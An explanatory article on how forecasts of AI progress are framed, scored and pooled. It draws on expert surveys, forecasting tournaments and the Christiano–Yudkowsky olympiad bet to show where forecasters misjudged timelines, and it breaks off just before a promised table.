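# How reliable forecasts of AI progress are, and how competition between developers affects them

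## How a forecast of AI progress is stated and scored

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given ability, or how far it will have come by a given date. Forecasters survey AI researchers, run tournaments in which many people answer the same questions, extend past trends, and listen to what the heads of AI companies expect. Governments and investors act on these forecasts, so their accuracy matters. A forecast can place progress too early or too late, and it can also express more certainty than the evidence supports.

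Much AI progress happens inside a few companies, the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They compete for customers, for investment to buy chips and data centres, and for the few people who know how to build these models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes how these four companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025. Each model briefly took top places on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, before the next release overtook it. The report also suggests that some firms invest for fear of falling behind a rival, and that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent.

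### Turning a claim into a question

The claim "AI will soon match mathematicians" is too vague to score as right or wrong. "Soon" doesn't give a date, and mathematicians do many things, from contest problems to research that takes years. To turn the claim into a forecasting question, someone has to add a date, a measure and a rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters call deciding the answer by that rule "resolving" the question, and the outcome is its "resolution".

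After a long argument about how AI would develop, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, each made a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the question as whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, under time limits, at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

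To close a loophole, the AI has to exist before the contest, because one trained afterward might have learned from the published solutions. Yudkowsky objected to another condition, taken from an existing challenge, that required the developer to release the AI as open source before the first day. He feared that such a rule could make the forecast fail on a technicality when the ability already existed.

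A forecaster who correctly predicts an advance in AI can still lose because of how the question is worded. AI systems reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Yet on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, the question *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) resolved "no" on 29 July, because it required a system that outsiders could already use. A 2021 question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was about when an open-source AI would win olympiad gold, and it stayed open, with an estimate of August 2026. A more permissive Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, required only a gold-medal score within human time limits, reported by reliable publications within a month of the contest.

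Sometimes a person judges whether a forecast came true. A Manifold market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders argued over whether a new model's success on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano wrote that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

Even when a forecast resolves clearly, what it measures can differ from the original claim. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* objected that olympiad gold would not mean AI had beaten humans at mathematics, since proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities. In a question closer to research, Metaculus asks when an AI "operating independently" will settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems, and have the result published in a peer-reviewed outlet. Under that wording,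 the question would stay open if people and an AI found a proof together, or if a proof were still awaiting peer review.

### Scoring a single forecast

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule gives each forecast a numerical score. The two best-known rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

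The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: (*p* − *y*)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Zero is perfect here too, and worse forecasts fall further below it. (Waghmare and Ziegel put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better; *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) has the sign used here.)

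Suppose Ana gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens. Ana's Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben's is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Their log scores are ln 0.10 = −2.30 and ln 0.30 = −1.20. Ben does better under both rules, although he too thought the event unlikely.

If the event does not happen, Ana's Brier score is 0.10² = 0.01 and Ben's is 0.30² = 0.09. The log scores are ln 0.90 = −0.11 for Ana and ln 0.70 = −0.36 for Ben. Ana now scores better, but by a much smaller margin than Ben does when the event happens. On the Brier score, her margin is 0.08 and his is 0.32, so over many such questions they would tie if one event in five happened. A single resolved question is weak evidence of which of them forecasts better.

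The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose Ana privately believes the chance is 20%. If her penalty were the plain gap, it would average 0.32 for an honest forecast of 20% and only 0.20 for a forecast of 0%, so she would do best to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her forecast doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when she states what she believes. Ana's expected penalty is now 0.16 if she states 20% and 0.20 if she states 0%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when the honest forecast alone gives the lowest expected penalty, and the logarithmic score also has this property. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that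 counting how often a forecast fell on the right side of 50% does not. Under that count, Ana and Ben would both be wrong and would score the same.

The Brier and log scores treat forecasts near 0 and 100% differently. When an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, and after a forecast of 0.1% it is just under 1. The log scores are −4.61 and −6.91, and a forecast of exactly zero gets minus infinity. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for settings where overconfidence is less dangerous. The choice of rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. If events of the kind Ana and Ben are forecasting happen 19% of the time, Ana's constant 10% has the better average Brier score and Ben's constant 30% has the better average log score. More data would not settle the disagreement, because different proper rules can rank two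 imperfect forecasters differently however many forecasts are scored.

Christiano used the base-2 logarithmic rule to score his disagreement with Yudkowsky. If Christiano's forecast is taken as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if no AI did. Taken literally, this means an AI winning gold should double the weight an observer gives Yudkowsky relative to Christiano, but Christiano was reluctant to draw that conclusion because neither of them had studied the question very carefully.

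### Calibration, overconfidence and directional bias

Average scores measure accuracy, meaning how close the stated probabilities came to what happened. Calibration is a narrower property that can only be judged over many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will occur. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If 30% of the events on a list occur, someone who says 30% every time has perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gives half the list 10% and the other half 50%, and is right about both rates, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.17.

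Forecasters can be miscalibrated in different ways. The table below shows the records of three invented forecasters on questions of the form "Will AI reach this level by that date?" Each made 100 forecasts at each probability, and each entry is how many of those 100 events happened.

| Stated probability | Well calibrated | Overconfident | Expects progress too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 25 |
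| 30% | 30 | 38 | 48 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 66 |
| 70% | 70 | 62 | 83 |
| 90% | 90 | 75 | 96 |

An overconfident forecaster states probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, so events rated unlikely happen more often than forecast and events rated nearly certain happen less often. A forecaster with a directional bias expects progress too early or too late. The right-hand column shows the late case, in which advances happen more often than forecast at every probability level. The overconfident and late forecasters look identical in the 10% row. A record made up only of advances that people thought unlikely, and that then happened, therefore cannot show whether forecasters were overconfident or expected progress too late.

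The same distinction applies to forecasts of dates. Take the first AI gold at the olympiad, which came in 2025, and imagine a forecaster in 2022 whose middle estimate is 2033, with 90% confidence in the range 2028 to 2040. That forecast is eight years too slow. It is also too certain, because the true year lies outside a range that was supposed to be nearly safe. With the same middle estimate and a range of 2024 to 2055, it would be just as slow but would have allowed for what happened. A forecaster who named 2023, and was 90% sure of 2022 to 2024, would have been too fast and too certain. (To score a whole spread of dates, forecasters can use a relative of the Brier score that Waghmare and Ziegel describe, the continuous ranked probability score. It applies the Brier score to "Will it have happened by then?" at every possible date and adds up the results.)

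Forecasters expected slower progress than the olympiad result showed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) gave the result a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* About one in 43 events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance will still happen, so this miss alone does not prove that the superforecasters were habitually overconfident.

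Forecasts can be too high for some aspects of AI and too low for others. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a call for new predictions, reviewed a group's forecasts for 2025. On average, the group had been about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI.

### Why forecasts of AGI have no score yet

People ask most often when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so nobody has a track record of predicting it and there is no outcome to score forecasts against. Predictions that named a year now past are a partial exception, since they have failed. The RAND report cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable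 from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. But predictions that put AGI too late cannot be shown wrong until it arrives.

Forecasts can move by years before there is an outcome to check them against. Barnett wrote the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* in 2020. In October 2025 its central estimate was October 2033. By March 2026 the estimate was September 2032, and later that year it was November 2030. Those changes may be sensible responses to news, but the question has not resolved, so it is not yet known whether they made the forecast better.

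Forecasts also depend heavily on how a question defines AGI. At the time of the November 2030 estimate, Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027, more than three years sooner. The criteria for the harder question, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, include passing a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, scoring at least 90% on a broad test of knowledge, and assembling a model Ferrari from written instructions. An AI that did most office work but could not assemble the car would not meet these criteria. The 2022 tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Wording also matters in surveys, where AI researchers' median forecasts for two descriptions of machines that can replace human workers were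 69 years apart.

Forecasts of AI progress can refer to different kinds of events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the delay may be shorter for AI. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

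Sarma and colleagues doubt that accuracy on short-range questions shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. They contrast asking whether an AI will score above 90% on a named benchmark by 2025 with asking when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. Someone who does well on the first question may be good at judging how fast scores on that benchmark are rising, but the benchmark will probably fall out of use within fifteen years. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so selecting the most accurate participants would not have favoured any one long-run view. AI researchers mostly lack a forecasting record and superforecasters mostly lack expertise in AI, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

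## Surveys of AI researchers

Knowing how AI works does not by itself make researchers good at predicting when it will reach a given level. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) analyzed 95 predictions and found that experts' forecasts were no different from non-experts'. The experts contradicted one another, and both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

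The comparison between experts and non-experts by Armstrong and Sotala was mistaken. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was an error. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's work, pointed out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that Armstrong and Sotala's public dataset does not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sarma and colleagues still cited the finding in 2026, but it is not evidence that expertise is useless. The predictions do disagree, spanning about a century, so many of them must be wrong, although the whole collection could still be informative, as AI Impacts argues in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*.

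### How answers become a date

Katja Grace has led four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. Grace's team emailed everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The team offered each respondent $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers.

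The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

The survey had a 15% response rate, so its results could be biased if the people who replied differed from those who did not. Grace and colleagues compared samples of the two groups. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so the survey underrepresents both. People in Asia also replied less often than average. Respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and Grace infers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that an unbiased sample would have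 given earlier dates. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would come, so enthusiasts evidently did not dominate the survey. However, most of its dates come from people who had not studied the question closely.

Each person supplied three points. Half of them named the number of years until they would give HLMI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half stated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Suppose a researcher answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers among those who named years. Grace and colleagues turned such answers into a smooth curve *F*(*t*), the probability that HLMI will have arrived *t* years from now. They used the gamma family of curves, which has one adjustable number for shape and one for scale, and picked the pair of numbers that made this sum as small as possible:

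(*F*(5) − 0.1)² + (*F*(20) − 0.5)² + (*F*(50) − 0.9)²

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that in the worst cases one of the points had no effect on the fit. One respondent had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such a difference adds little to the squared error, for the same reason that the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. The flaw mattered little to this survey's pooled result, which barely changed when Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points.

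How the forecasts are pooled matters more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and their headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. This is not the date that a middle-ranking researcher would give, though people often call it the median forecast. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% but the middle figure is 10%. Adamczewski instead took the middle figure for each year, which produced a narrower curve, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. He had no firm view on which method is better.

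The survey also had a second description of nearly the same event, "full automation of labour", and the table gives the pooled dates for both.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The even-chance date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues had also widened the survey from two venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers to everyone else, so the new invitees do not explain the jump. The dates given for a 10% chance, however, were still slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. The 2023 even-chance date fell in the 2040s, and an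 older expert survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had already reported a median estimate of an even chance by 2040 to 2050.

A single date also doesn't show how widely the researchers disagreed. Among those who estimated the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, about one in seven said seven years or less and about one in seven said 50 or more. The thin band around the average curve in the published graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of opinion.

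### Two descriptions, 69 years apart

The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when every occupation is fully automatable. In 2023 the pooled forecast was 2047 for machines that can do all tasks and 2116 for machines that can do all occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

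They do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Respondents who got the occupation question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may think of employers actually replacing workers, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

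Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. He proposes treating the two questions as one. Taking the median of the pooled answers for each year gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A combined figure stops readers from picking the date they like, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers that contradict each other.

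Answers also change with the form of the question, even when the milestone stays the same. Sarma and colleagues put this effect at ten to 15 years, and for HLMI in 2023 it was slightly larger. Respondents who named years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who stated probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. In Adamczewski's figures for individual answers, the median respondent who named a year gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years, but the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. Grace assigned people to the two versions at random, so a difference between the groups cannot explain this. She and her colleagues average the two versions with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Using either version alone would have moved their headline date of 2047 by seven to ten years.

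### How the nearer milestones turned out

HLMI has not arrived, but the surveys also covered dozens of narrower tasks, some of which AI has since done. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, a writer on science and forecasting, graded 32 of them. For the 2016 survey, he found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did.

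The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than the researchers expected and none came later. Some had already been reached when the researchers answered. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT met five more within about three months of the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

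The count of nine milestones early and none late overstates the bias. Alexander's grading ends in 2023, and the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could yet have come late. The forecast ranges are better evidence. Eight of the nine milestones came so early that the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it. If the ranges were well calibrated, we would expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to come that early. One product caused several of the eight, so they are not independent misses, but the 2022 respondents do seem to have expected progress to be slower than it was and to have been too certain of their forecasts.

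Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the task instead of estimating a date. They would have said a few years for something easy, five to ten for something harder, and about fifty for something very hard. If so, the 2016 group did well largely because "about seven years" happened to be right for several tasks that year. People who gave the same numbers of years in 2022 would have given dates six years later than the 2016 group's. The typical date moved three years later, so respondents fell about halfway between repeating the earlier dates and repeating the earlier numbers of years.

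### Mathematics

The surveys' clearest miss was in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. The 2023 survey also included a harder task, in which an AI would be given a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and would have to solve one without further human input. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year. The pooled forecast for this task was 27 years, the longest for any of the 39 tasks and three years longer than the forecast for HLMI. These two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since machines could outperform mathematicians and still fail at a problem that no mathematician has solved. When respondents named jobs that would be among the last to be automated,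 they most often chose ones in the "computer and mathematical" category, which includes their own.

Grace's team surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the solution stands, it came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so one lucky success does not explain the miss. The median had also moved in the wrong direction, from about 2050 in 2023 to about 2054 a year later. This kept the achievement 27 to 30 years away, much as Alexander's account would predict.

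Experts on a standing panel came closer, although their question was easier. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30% or less. If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, a forecast of 60% earns a Brier score of 0.16 and a forecast of 30% earns 0.49. These scores somewhat overstate the panel's accuracy, because a forecast for 2040 doesn't show whether anyone expected the result within about a year.

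Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He now calls that estimate "woefully off". He arrived at it because he expected scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, to rise more slowly than they did, even though he was more optimistic about benchmark scores than most panel members. He also thought the gap between solving such problems and having a new mathematical idea was larger than it proved to be.

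In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but Todd chose this exchange after the outcome was known, so it is weak evidence of how accurate either man would be over a long list of questions, including those where AI progressed more slowly than its promoters expected.

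### Vote shares and probabilities

The same panel also forecast how far AI would progress by the end of 2030, using three scenarios labelled slow, moderate and rapid. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. A critic objected that people who expected less than this had no scenario to choose, and that the label "slow" made a good deal of progress sound like the minimum. A researcher at the Institute replied that panel members only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. His reply answers the complaint about missing options, but people who disagree this much about what AI can do today may mean quite different things by the same answer.

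The Institute made a more serious error in reporting the results. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panel members had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, and so should someone who thinks 30% is only the most likely share. Another person might see a 60% chance of progress so fast that every member will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that none will. The average of those outcomes is 60%, but the most likely vote share is 100%, and the question does not make clear which number to give.

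The Institute asked experts to predict how a panel would vote because no measurement can settle which of three loosely defined scenarios came true. The vote gives the Institute a result to check answers against, so it can reward accurate ones. But the vote shares cannot be converted back into probabilities. By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected its report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

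## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy, whereas Grace's team offered researchers the same $50 regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. Tournament participants can also revise their probabilities as news comes in. The organisers can combine everyone's answers into a single forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones.

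### How tournaments reward and pool forecasts

In December 2020 Metaculus opened a tournament on AI progress, with three rounds of about 30 questions each, about developments six, 12 and 24 months ahead. A participant's score on each question was an average over the time the question was open, which rewarded forecasting early and revising promptly. Participants also earned points for being more accurate than the crowd, so hard questions were as worthwhile as easy ones.

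The scoring rule rewarded honest forecasts, but the $43,500 in forecasting prizes went only to the top five in each round and the top five overall, which gave participants a slight incentive to overstate their confidence. A participant who agreed with the crowd on every question and answered honestly would finish in the middle and win nothing. If she said 95% wherever she believed 80%, she would probably score worse, but with luck she could finish in the top five.

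Pooling forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose three people give an event 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31, while their average forecast of 50% scores a better 0.25. Under the Brier score, the average forecast always does at least as well as the forecasters' average score, and the margin is the variance of the forecasts, here 0.06. Organisers often use the median instead, which lacks this guarantee but limits the effect of one extreme forecast. Neither method removes an error that all the forecasters share.

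The accuracy of a pooled forecast also depends on who is in the pool. In tournaments on politics and economics, superforecasters' pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146 and ordinary participants' had 0.195 (lower is better), according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). AI systems now compete too, and their results show that weak forecasters can make a pool less accurate. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind.

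### The contests before 2022

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the Metaculus tournament had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested for directional bias by checking how much of the crowd's probability lay below each true value. If the crowd had no bias, the true values would be spread evenly, with half of them above its median. Prieto found no bias across all questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Benchmark scores rose faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain the difference.

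The result for computing power has little bearing on AI. Some of those questions were about a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the graphics chips used to train AI. Prieto also suspected that the number of papers over six months depended more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

The crowd was also too certain when it expected fast progress. True values fell below its 10th percentile more often than they fell between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, four times as many would have fallen between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th. About 70% of the crowd's final forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible range. On a logarithmic score where an even spread earns zero, the crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all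 numerical questions on the site. Forecasts did no better on questions with 100 participants than on those with 25.

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to forecast AI scores on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school competitions. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters on the site Hypermind expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. They expected 13% on MATH and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

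Expertise did not improve forecasts in 2021. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even less. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that larger models alone would not be enough. Steinhardt did much better a year later, after seeing the contest's results. The actual scores for July 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both near the middle.

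### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and about dozens of nearer-term developments. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, explained the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could debate, and finally each team saw what the others had forecast. Participants also voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

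The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of the short-range forecasts. For the long-range questions, a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so they asked people for their own beliefs and rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method, which they call reciprocal scoring, on 1,500 members of the public. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither reward. However, if the superforecasters share an error, reciprocal scoring rewards everyone else for repeating it.

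The organisers chose the experts from about 500 applicants, selecting those whose work showed expertise, so they were not a random sample of their fields. According to the full report, as quoted in readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI's dangers. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The AI experts may therefore have followed AI progress more closely, or expected more of it, than most people in the field.

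By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. AI did better than the participants had expected on four of them. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
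| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four outcomes, not only the olympiad result. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the superforecasters' product. This ratio overstates the experts' advantage because it treats the outcomes as independent, when all four depended on improvements in language models. Even the experts gave the outcomes an average probability of only about one in four.

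Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters and were further off. The experts' better forecasts on AI may be partly due to a general tendency to expect more from the technologies they study.

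Neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, whose average was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the third percentile.

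Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

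### Why the results did not settle the argument about risk

AI experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI's long-term dangers. The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to these beliefs, so it could not resolve the disagreement.

The short-range questions could hardly have separated the two sides. Karger found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar median forecasts for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought 22 people together to look for better questions. It reports that the worried group in that project gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Karger said that the best question they found that would resolve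 by 2030 was expected to narrow this gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so the sceptics also expected very capable AI.

In the original tournament, too, neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, but half of the experts left before it ended, and Karger puts little weight on the change.

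Discussion can also make a forecast worse. When experts and superforecasters predicted the cost of the most expensive AI training run, the experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, according to a reader of the full report who commented on the Planned Obsolescence article. The experts' final forecast for 2024 was $65 million, and the superforecasters' was $35 million. Karger expected both to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off.

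### The expert panel compared with outcomes

The Institute is asking its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a new set of questions roughly every month for three years. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), it collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry.

In October 2026 Todd compared some of the panel's forecasts with what had happened. The time horizon in the table comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

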